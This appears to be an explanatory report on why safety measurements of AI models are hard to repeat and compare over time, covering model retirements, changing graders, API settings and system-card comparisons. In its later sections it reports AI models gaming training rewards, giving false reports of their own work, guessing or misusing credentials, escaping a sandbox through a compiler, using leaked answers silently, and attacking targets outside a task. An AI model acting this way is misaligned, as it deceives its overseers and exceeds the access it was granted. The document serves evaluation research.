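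This longer API access doesn't always show researchers how ChatGPT behaved towards ordinary users. OpenAI offered developers separate chat variants, such as `chatgpt-4o-latest` and `gpt-5-chat-latest`, which were meant to match what people used in ChatGPT. It shut those two down in February and July 2026, months before the other versions of the same models. The remaining versions may behave differently from what ChatGPT's users saw, for instance in how readily they flatter users.

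Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retired models are almost never completely deleted. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

Some customers can pay to keep using a model after its retirement date. OpenAI invites developers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity for a model it has shut down. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, exempts customers from its cutoff if they have a private arrangement with the model's provider. A large company may find this worthwhile, but few academic groups could afford to reserve machines for a model they test twice a year.

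### Different hosts, different dates

Cloud companies that host other companies' models often set their own retirement schedules. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists no end date for the model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and specifies at least six months' notice. A researcher who misses Anthropic's deadline can probably still test Opus 4.5 on Bedrock for some months. AWS warns customers that only its own dates apply on Bedrock, but it follows OpenAI's terms for at least one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

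The April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 has three end dates. Microsoft lists October 14, 2026 for Azure and October 14, 2027 for Azure Government, a separate service for public bodies. OpenAI lists January 14, 2027 for its own API. Customers who qualify for Azure Government therefore get 30 months of access to the snapshot, compared with 18 months on standard Azure.

Partners can also drop a model before its developer does. According to *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026*, the data company Snowflake was due to stop offering OpenAI's o4-mini that month, six months before OpenAI shut the model down. But in the same list, Snowflake planned to offer Claude Sonnet 3.7 until April 28, more than two months after Anthropic retired it. Google's own services differ too. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported,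 more than five weeks after Google began rerouting requests for it on the developer API.

A study should record which service it used as well as which model. Published shutdown dates can be wrong or out of date. OpenAI lists two for one GPT-4 preview, in March and October 2026. A developer reported in *Deprecation notice* that the model was already unavailable by the time OpenAI announced the second date.

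### What research loses

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies". They may lose the model halfway through their experiments. To compare it with other models, they have to rely on old results or saved responses, and can't test it on a different prompt.

An early case involved Codex, a family of OpenAI coding models that shares its name with a later product. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut the models down three days later. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) noted in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. OpenAI responded to such criticism by promising researchers continued access. Its deprecation list gives a second shutdown date for the main Codex model, January 4, 2024, so the objections seem to have gained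 researchers about nine months of access.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a study by the research organization METR, traced how the length of task that AI models can complete had grown since 2019. OpenAI had shut down the original GPT-3 and the early GPT-3.5 models in January 2024, so the team used the replacements OpenAI recommended, which were different models: `davinci-002` for GPT-3 and `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` for GPT-3.5. The substitution matters little for the recent part of the trend, which rests on later models. The two early points are harder to trust, because nobody outside OpenAI can run the originals to see how closely the substitutes match them. OpenAI also scheduled both substitutes for shutdown on September 28, 2026, so a team that wanted to extend the study to new tasks after that date would have to replace them too.

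That study measured capability. Such a swap is a bigger problem for a study of misbehavior, because further training can change how often a model refuses, flatters or deceives while leaving its abilities much the same. A replacement with similar coding scores may therefore behave quite differently.

When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down, on the same date, the fine-tuned versions that customers have trained further on their own data. Researchers use fine-tuning to study how misbehavior arises. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On unrelated questions, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, and its standard API will no longer run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o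 after January 14. Other teams will then be unable to run or recreate these models there.

Providers also withdraw the tools that testers use. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where developers could build and run tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026, and directed users to another product. When it retired its small coding model `codex-mini-latest` in February 2026, it also dropped a command-running tool that worked only with that model. Even someone with the model's saved weights would have had to rebuild the tool before repeating an old test that used it.

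These losses are more serious because tests and models expire on different schedules. Suppose designers replace a test after two years, and each model stays available for 13 months. Models released when the test was new will have been gone for 11 months when its successor appears, so outsiders cannot run the new test on them. Only models released in roughly the second year can be given both tests, so any comparison with the earliest models has to go through these later ones. If testers fail even once to run both tests on them while they are available, that indirect comparison becomes impossible too.

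### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers let anyone download the weights. Snowflake withdrew its own Arctic model from its Cortex service in April 2026, but people who have the weights can still run it. The METR study needed no substitute for GPT-2, its oldest model, because OpenAI had released the weights in 2019. Betley and colleagues reproduced their result, in a weaker form, on an open-weight Qwen model, which other teams can continue to study after GPT-4o is gone.

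A model that stays available can still be hard to run. Arctic has about 480 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, so running it takes a server full of expensive chips. The software for running a model also changes over the years, and somebody has to keep a working version of it. But a research group can plan for both, and no company can impose a deadline on the work.

Open-weight models can't supply the missing results for closed models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, however. Their developers use different training data and safety training, so a fall in deception among successive Qwen models would be weak evidence of a fall among successive Claude models. Closed models also often come with filters and monitors that block some requests and answers, whereas people who download weights can leave such protections out. A long record of open-weight models could still show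 whether misbehavior has changed among those models and help testers check whether a new test is harsher than an old one.

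## Can a measurement change while the model and the test keep their names?

Repeating last year's test on a model that is still available can give a different result for reasons unrelated to the model. A table of results often identifies the model only by a product name and the test only by a benchmark name, with very little about the grader, harness and settings. Companies can change the model or the test without changing its name.

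### Which model answered?

The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model called `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. The name is an alias that DeepSeek moved through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) give this example in *Silent Updates*, an audit of what companies disclose about changes they make after release.

The audit covers seven hosts, which mostly serve other companies' models, and nine companies that serve their own. One researcher scored the nine companies on 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The companies earned 44% of the available points on average, from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere. The table shows the findings that matter most for repeating a test.

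| Practice | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents names that stay fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot used in its safety tests | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one tested | 0 |

Anthropic is the only company that names its tested snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots. OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the company's API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card doesn't link the two sets of names, so a researcher trying to reproduce the results has to guess which model to request.

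The zero in the last row reflects a strict standard, under which a company would have to let outsiders confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters all match the ones it tested. Researchers who trust the company can request a dated snapshot instead. But a stronger guarantee is practical for the model itself. Replicate, one of the hosts, keeps old versions available and labels each one with a hash, a code computed from the version's contents that changes if the contents do.

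Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, not how often they change models without announcing it. Their results show that the absence of an announcement is weak evidence that a model hasn't changed. Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in them. None of the seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot reveals which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

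Aliases can also affect the figures for older models in a comparison. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures at launch. A reader could therefore mistake a later version's result for that of the model as first released.

The text a fixed snapshot produces may still change over time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* listed a watermark on text from three models released months earlier. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text, and developers usually create it by slightly influencing the choice between likely words. The watermark should have little effect on a misbehavior rate, but testers who compare outputs word for word could notice a difference.

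A model's answers can also depend on who hosts it, because some hosts round its weights to fewer digits to save memory. Together AI says it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed 4-bit format, but Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

### When the grader changes

The best evidence on changing graders comes from Perspective, a free service that scores how toxic a text is. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time but didn't announce every update, and researchers couldn't request a specific version.

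Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by running unchanged text through Perspective again. They first used RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 text snippets that researchers use to test whether models continue them in a toxic way. Perspective rated 21,744 of the prompts as toxic in 2020 and 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46%.

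They also rescored stored outputs from 37 models on HELM, a widely used public benchmark. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed. HELM had been running for only about six months.

Rescoring usually lowered the toxicity scores. So if a benchmark keeps its old scores for old models and grades each new model with the current service, a new model can look less toxic than its predecessors even if it writes identical text. This would produce a false downward trend in misbehavior.

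Researchers will soon be unable to check for such errors. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw stopped considering new requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new toxicity grader with Perspective on the same texts, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for future models' outputs.

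Perspective is a specialized classifier, whereas many current tests of misbehavior use a general AI model as the grader. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the effect of upgrading such a grader. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score 348 machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions. Grading research differs from grading misbehavior, but both use the same kind of grader.

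The three upgrades had different effects. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set of proposals, but the difference on ordinary proposals could be due to chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the ordinary proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might have missed the problem.

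Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each kind of change. If the new grader shifts all scores by a similar amount, testers can convert the old scores. If it ranks the responses differently, testers have to regrade the old responses. No conversion will work in that case, because two responses with the same old score may get different new ones. If it gives nearly everything the same score, testers shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang suggest that about 200 trial gradings are enough to tell which problem a new grader has.

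Pass-or-fail verdicts make conversion harder still. Suppose 1% of model X's responses are clearly harmful and another 10% are borderline, while for model Y the figures are 4% and 1%. A grader that passes borderline responses gives X a misbehavior rate of 1% and Y a rate of 4%. A stricter grader that fails them gives 11% and 5%, which reverses the order. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't convert one grader's rates into the other's, because the difference depends on how many borderline responses each model gives.

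Anthropic made a change of this kind in May 2026. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the company replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader for its main set of harmful requests. The old grader tended to give extreme scores, and the new one catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed as harmless. Anthropic warns that scores for earlier models may differ slightly from those in previous cards.

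Claude Mythos Preview's share of harmless responses fell slightly, from 97.84% in April to 97.23% in the May card. The April figure comes from *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the model's system card. The share of harmful responses rose from 2.16% to 2.77%, an increase of more than a quarter for the same model. The grader probably accounts for at least part of this, though Anthropic also mentions other routine updates to the test.

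Another shift followed within two months, when Opus 4.8's score fell from 97.98% in its own card to 97.46% in the July card for Claude Opus 5. In the July card, Anthropic attributes such differences only to "routine evaluation updates". The drop is about as large as the improvement from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 that Anthropic reported in May, so a reader who compared Opus 4.7's score in the May card with Opus 4.8's in the July card would see almost no improvement.

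Graders are themselves models that companies retire. Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4 from its API in June 2026, weeks after it stopped using the model as a grader. It also replaced Opus 4.1, which has since been retired, in its tests with long conversations. Opus 4.1 had graded these conversations and played the user who tries to get harmful help. The replacement, Opus 4.6, is a slightly stricter grader and a more persuasive user, so the tests became harder in two ways while keeping their names.

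Changing the grader doesn't always change scores much. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded nine models' answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 later regraded the stored answers. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 percentage points. At least some of these tasks have short, definite answers, such as true or false. Grading those takes much less interpretation than deciding whether a detailed answer about drug use is harmful advice or sensible harm reduction.

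The software that reads a grader's verdicts can also affect the score. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of AI graders debate which of two answers was better. In some pairings, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. It didn't log how often this happened, so the team couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

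### Settings that testers can no longer use

A language model usually generates text by choosing each word, or part of a word, at random from a list of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and two other settings, top_p and top_k, limit the list. Testers often set the temperature to zero so that the model nearly always picks the most likely candidate and repeated runs give similar results.

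Anthropic removed all three settings from the October 21, 2026 version of its API. Earlier API versions still accept them for older models but return an error if a tester sets a non-default value for Claude 4.7 or a later model. A test that specifies a temperature of zero can therefore run as written on Sonnet 4.6 but not on Opus 4.7.

Testers can still compare the two models at the default settings, but they need to retest the older model before it is retired, because a rate measured at zero temperature is a different quantity. A model that deceives the user in 30% of runs of a particular case at the default temperature may do so in almost none or almost all of them at zero.

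Some older tests also use prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. For example, a tester might begin an answer to a dangerous request with "Sure, here are the steps" to see whether the model carries on. Anthropic warns that prefilling or setting the temperature can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. A tester can still send the request without the prefilled words, but the test then no longer measures whether the model resists the same trick.

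Other conditions have disappeared as well. Users can't turn off extended reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, so nobody can measure how the model behaves without it. Anthropic's system cards average results with and without reasoning for models that offer both, but use only results with reasoning for models that always have it on, such as Fable 5.1. A single column can therefore contain both kinds of score.

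Such changes are especially likely to affect tests of agents. Testers can't force Opus 5.5 to use a tool. For this model, Anthropic's API also rejects an earlier tool for operating a computer, although Amazon Bedrock still accepts that tool. A tester may have to change either the harness or the host. Tests that send plain text at the default settings are much easier to preserve.

Testers can also lose their own setup if they keep it on a provider's platform. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Evals platform and its service for storing reusable prompts on the same day. Users had nearly six months to move their tests and prompts elsewhere. That was enough time for an active team, but a team that had finished its study in 2024 might have missed the announcement.

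### The same weights with different safeguards

Users usually experience a model together with a product's system prompt, filters and monitoring. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 shows how much the system prompt alone can matter. Anthropic gave its models the same set of harmful requests both through the API without a system prompt and with the system prompt from its chat product, claude.ai. The table converts the published scores into shares of harmful responses.

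| Model | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 has the highest misbehavior rate, with 94.67% of its responses harmless. With the prompt, 99.53% are harmless, almost the same as the best model in the table. Its misbehavior rate is about eleven times lower with the prompt, while Opus 5's is only two and a half times lower. On these requests, Fable 5.1 is therefore less safe than Opus 5 as a bare model but safer as the chat product.

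No standard correction can convert results without a system prompt into results with one, because the system prompt can accompany better or worse results depending on the model. In the May card's long conversations about child safety, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 95% of the time without a system prompt and 84% of the time on claude.ai. For Opus 4.7, the rate was 83% without a system prompt and 97% on claude.ai.

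A product's system prompt can also change after the model's release. In July, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 gave harmful responses to 1.49% of these requests on claude.ai. In September it reported 0.46%. Fable 5's rate without a system prompt was identical in both cards, and so were the claude.ai figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The most likely explanation is a new system prompt for Fable 5, but Anthropic doesn't give a specific cause, and it may not have rerun the tests whose results stayed the same.

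None of these figures includes the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, such as automatic monitoring. Companies that host a model may add their own safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure filters content by default when serving OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API doesn't apply the same filter. If the filter blocks a harmful answer before the tester sees it, the tester may count the model as having behaved well.

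### What to record

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the model's outputs, their scores, the code and the date of scoring. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest regrading a fixed control set each time, and regrading all the earlier models if the control set's scores have moved. Yang and colleagues add the grader's raw answers and the rules for handling answers the software can't read. Together with the problems described above, this gives the following list for anyone who wants a misbehavior rate to be repeatable:

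- the model's exact snapshot, the service that hosted it and the date of each run, with a hash of the weights and their numerical precision where these are available
- every test item in full, including the instructions for any simulated user and the snapshot of the model that played it
- the harness code, tools and API version, along with all sampling and reasoning settings, including those left at their defaults
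- the full system prompt, any filters that were active, and any rule that sent some requests to a different model
- the grader's snapshot, settings, instructions and cutoff for counting a response as misbehavior
- the rules for reading the grader's verdicts, and the number of verdicts the software couldn't read
- the grader's scores on a control set that people have also graded
- the number of runs per item, and every response with its verdict, including failed runs, so that a later grader can assess the same material

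## How do developers compare a new model with earlier ones?

Because tests change, developers usually run the current version of their test suite on both the new model and a few recent predecessors, then publish the results side by side. The older models' scores are therefore new measurements, which can differ from the ones in their own system cards. Anthropic warns of this under many of the tables in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

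Rerunning the new test on the old model supplies the rate that was missing from the two-model example, so readers can compare models fairly within one card. A longer history is harder to build from a series of cards when each covers only a few models.

### The automated audit

Anthropic's broadest test of misbehavior is its automated behavioral audit. An AI model called the investigator is given a scenario and tests how the model under study, the target, behaves in it. The investigator can write the target's system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, or give the target real tools on an isolated computer. It can also rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. An AI judge then reads the transcripts and scores the target on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users, helping with misuse, and acting without required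 human approval.

Between its April card for Claude Mythos Preview and its September card, Anthropic nearly doubled the size of the audit and changed the models that run it.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | about 1,150 | about 2,100 |
| Sessions per model | about 2,300 | about 4,100 |
| Investigators | Opus 4.6 with reduced safeguards, Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, Mythos 5 without safeguards |
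| Judge | the same two models | Mythos 5 |
| New model | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.1 |
| Earlier models in the written comparison | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 |

The two written comparisons have no model in common. Even if they had shared one, it would probably have scored differently in the two rounds, because an unchanged model can look worse when a more skilful investigator tests it. In April, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier investigators at drawing out worrying behavior.

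A model's average score also depends on the mix of scenarios, because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, including dimensions that have little to do with the scenario. Suppose that on fraud, a model scores 3 points above the minimum in 100 relevant scenarios and the minimum in the other 1,050. Its average is 0.26 points above the minimum. If Anthropic adds 950 scenarios that have nothing to do with fraud, the average falls to 0.14 points above the minimum, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Anthropic acknowledges that many scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and calls them "valuable primarily for comparing models".

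Using Claude models to judge Claude models could also distort the comparison. In April, Anthropic checked for this by running the whole audit twice, with a different investigator and judge each time. The details of the findings changed, but Mythos Preview was not significantly worse than an older model in one run and significantly better in the other on any measure. In September, Anthropic used only one judge, but separately tested whether models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos 5.1 did so by about 0.1 points out of 10, and was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. Mythos 5, which judged the September audit, showed no clear bias.

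Reusing past failures in a test can bias the comparison in a subtler way. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which a model had acted recklessly. In April, these sessions came from Opus 4.6 and early versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic notes that a new model would look safer on such scenarios if it were just as reckless but in different situations. It expected any bias to favor Sonnet 4.6 slightly, since none of the sessions came from that model. A developer that keeps adding its current models' failures to a test will tend to give the next model an advantage.

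Outsiders can't rerun the internal audit, because Anthropic keeps most of the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. The company has released a smaller open-source version called Petri. In April, it used Petri 2.0 to compare Claude with other developers' models, running 362 investigations per model. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored the transcripts, and Anthropic averaged their scores. A public, versioned suite is easier to rerun years later. This comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview, though, which Anthropic expected to behave worse than the final one.

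### Training environments that several models share

Anthropic also compares models using records of their training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a great many tasks in simulated settings called environments and receives a reward when it succeeds. Some models learn to get the reward by cheating. For the September card, Anthropic used AI classifiers to look for misbehavior in the training episodes of every model released since Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

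Each model trained on a different mix of environments, so differences between their overall rates may come from the mix. To reduce this problem, Anthropic also gives results for environments that several models shared. The table shows the share of training episodes that the classifiers flagged.

| Behavior and environments | Earlier models | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| False report about its own work, shared environments | 0.59% (Opus 4.6), 0.46% (Sonnet 4.6), 0.16–0.30% (later models) | 0.18% |
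| Cheating that earned a reward, agentic coding | 0.12–0.44% | about 0.06% |
| Credential misuse, fixed set of older environments | below 0.01% | none flagged |
| Credential misuse, full training mix | not directly comparable | 0.43% |

The rate of false reports fell by more than two thirds between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1. A classifier flags an episode as a false report only when the model's final account clearly contradicts what it did. Nearly all the improvement came before Mythos 5.1, since at least one earlier model already had a rate of 0.16%.

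The cheating comparison is also a useful example of how to deal with a changing grader. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May, three months after Opus 4.6. The company must therefore have gone back and graded the older models' episodes with it, presumably from saved transcripts. Grading saved transcripts doesn't require running the old model again, so this kind of comparison could continue after the model is retired.

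However, these rates describe models during training, not the finished versions that customers use. The rate of rewarded cheating also depends on how many loopholes the environments contain, so closing loopholes would lower it even if models tried to cheat just as often. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, the judge flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate, but it still tried to cheat far more often than it succeeded.

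Credential misuse means using or searching for passwords and access keys that the model shouldn't have. Mythos 5.1 showed none on the fixed set of environments, but it was flagged in 0.43% of episodes on its full training mix. That is more than 40 times the upper limit for any model on the fixed set. The full mix includes newer environments that earlier models never trained in, and the 0.43% includes attempts that the model abandoned or corrected. The figures suggest that the older environments gave models few opportunities to misuse credentials, so the fixed set alone would have made the problem seem almost nonexistent.

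The higher figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 is worse than its predecessors either. During training, Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks opened with a login screen but gave the model no password. Models earned rewards by guessing common combinations such as "admin" and "admin123". Anthropic then built a new test with login screens and ran it on older models as well. All of its production models tried to guess the credentials in every task. Only the reruns on older models could show that the behavior predated the test, which was new in September 2026.

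Developers cannot always rerun a test on an earlier model under the same conditions. An outside partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed-off test environment, by exploiting a compiler that ran elsewhere. The partner searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing earlier. But the partner had tested Opus 5 only after fixing the vulnerability, so Anthropic has no evidence of what Opus 5 would have done before the fix.

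Some new measurements also have no earlier results to compare with. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and estimated that in about 29% of audit transcripts, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. The company had not applied the method to earlier models, so the April figure can't show whether the rate has risen or fallen.

### OpenAI's and Google's comparisons

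In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI usually compares the new model with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For a few tests, including the fixed set of jailbreaks and the medical benchmark HealthBench, it also gives results for GPT-5.5. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's short summary of the card, mentions no earlier model except GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) listed as one limitation of the launch figures that OpenAI chose its own previous system for comparison.

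OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks is a particularly careful comparison because it used the same tasks, product harness and monitor for both models. Each model had its own system prompt, however, so the prompts could explain some of the difference in results. The monitor flagged Astra less often than GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misbehavior and also for milder kinds, which it flagged in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. It flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials.

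OpenAI had also expanded its list of misbehavior types from 6 to 11 since earlier cards, so the totals in those cards covered fewer types than Astra's. Grading both models again with the longer list avoided this mismatch.

Later that month, OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of serious flags was 0.135% on the tasks in the Astra comparison and 0.131% on those in the GPT-6 Sol comparison. These similar rates suggest that the two sets of tasks were about equally demanding, so readers can cautiously compare Astra and GPT-6 Sol by their results relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 47% as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol had 64% as many.

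Outside testers often have less choice of which earlier model to compare against. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo used GPT-5.5 for the comparison because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult simulated hacking tasks. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute had developed the test for Astra, and OpenAI's account includes no result for an older model, so readers can't tell whether Astra did better than earlier models.

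Google's model cards report safety results as changes relative to the preceding model. This format shows the direction of the latest change but not the actual rate. An increase of 5% from a rate of 2% could mean a new rate of 7% if it refers to percentage points, or 2.1% if it is relative to the old rate. To reconstruct a longer trend, readers need every card in the series and must assume that the test stayed the same.

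Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, they report that Anthropic provides more information than the other two on comparisons with competitors. They also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because the tests relied on internal software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. They found similar practices across the industry. Readers therefore often can't extend a company's published comparison themselves.

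### How far back the comparisons reach

For each kind of result, the table shows the oldest model named in the written comparisons. The time runs from that model's release to the new model's.

| Developer and measure | New model | Oldest comparison | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, audit | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 months |
| Anthropic, audit | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 2 months |
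| Anthropic, audit | Opus 5, July 2026 | Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 2 months |
| Anthropic, audit | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 months |
| Anthropic, use of leaked answers | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 5 months |
| Anthropic, training episodes | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 7 months |
| OpenAI, most alignment tests | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | one generation |
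| OpenAI, fixed jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.5 | two generations |
| Google, safety changes | each new model | preceding model | one model |

In the test with leaked answers, Anthropic gives a model a coding task whose solution is hidden somewhere in the files and measures how often the model uses the solution without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did so 70.1% of the time, less often than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.

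Model retirement doesn't explain why the audit comparisons cover such a short period. When Anthropic published its September card, its API still offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 11 months old. Including that model in the audit would have nearly quadrupled the period covered. Anthropic also preserves the weights of retired models, so it could in principle test even older ones. Cost is a more likely reason, since each extra model means about 4,100 more sessions. Customers choosing between current models also have little use for results from last year's models. But each audit that leaves out an older model makes it harder to link results over the long run.

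### Ten small steps

Comparing each model with the one before it isn't enough to rank models across cards, even over five months of Anthropic's audits. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be slightly behind Mythos Preview, and in September it judged Mythos 5.1 to be better than Mythos 5. These judgments don't settle whether Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.1 is better. Opus 5 doesn't help, because it also did better than Mythos 5.

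Numerical scores let developers add up changes across releases, but small changes can still build up unnoticed. Suppose a developer accepts a new model if its misbehavior rate is at most one percentage point higher than its predecessor's. Over ten releases, the rate could rise from 2% to 12% even though every model passed the developer's check.

A limit on relative increases has the same weakness. If the rate rose by 5% of its previous value at each release, each card would show a 5% increase, but after ten releases the rate would be about 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). With a release every two months, this would take less than two years.

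No developer in these examples has announced such a rule, but companies often describe small differences as "comparable". In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on agentic safety, and in July it called Opus 5 comparable to or better than Opus 4.8. In September, it described Mythos 5.1's refusals of malicious requests as comparable to those of recent models. Even if each card calls a new model comparable to the one before it, the first and last models may not be comparable, because small differences can add up to a clear one.

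A system card's overall comparison can also cover sizable differences between models. On malicious tasks that involve operating a computer, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the time and Opus 5 refused 93.75%, a gap Anthropic points out in the detailed results. Simula's researchers criticize the June card more strongly, arguing that its reassuring summary understates regressions such as the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than earlier versions to compromise safety research.

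On Anthropic's main set of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses without a system prompt rose with each release, from 3.06% for Fable 5 to 3.33% for Sonnet 5, 3.66% for Opus 5 and 5.33% for Fable 5.1. The first increase, 0.27 points, is barely larger than its margin of error, which is about 0.26 if the two published margins are independent, so someone who saw only that increase could reasonably dismiss it. Over all four models, though, the rate rose by 74% in less than three months.

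The models in this sequence differ in size, so it doesn't show a steady decline within a single product line. The pattern also disappears when the models run with the claude.ai system prompt, where Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have almost identical rates. But the sequence shows why it matters to compare a new model with the oldest available one as well as the latest.

A shared rerun is also the best answer to the worry that small declines between models could add up unnoticed. Anthropic measured all four models in the same card, so readers don't have to add up three separate changes. They can subtract Fable 5's rate from Fable 5.1's and get 2.27 points, with a margin of roughly 0.8. This comparison shows any slow decline across the models in the table, but it reaches back only to the oldest of them, which in this case was 12 weeks old.

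### How errors add up

Measurement errors also grow along a chain of comparisons. The published margin for Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate is 0.73 points. Suppose the measured difference between each model and its predecessor has an independent error of 0.7 points. Independent errors partly cancel, so over ten comparisons the total error grows with the square root of the number:

0.7 × √10 ≈ 2.2 points

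A direct comparison between the first and last models would still have an error of only 0.7, so it would easily detect a total change of 2 points that the chain could miss.

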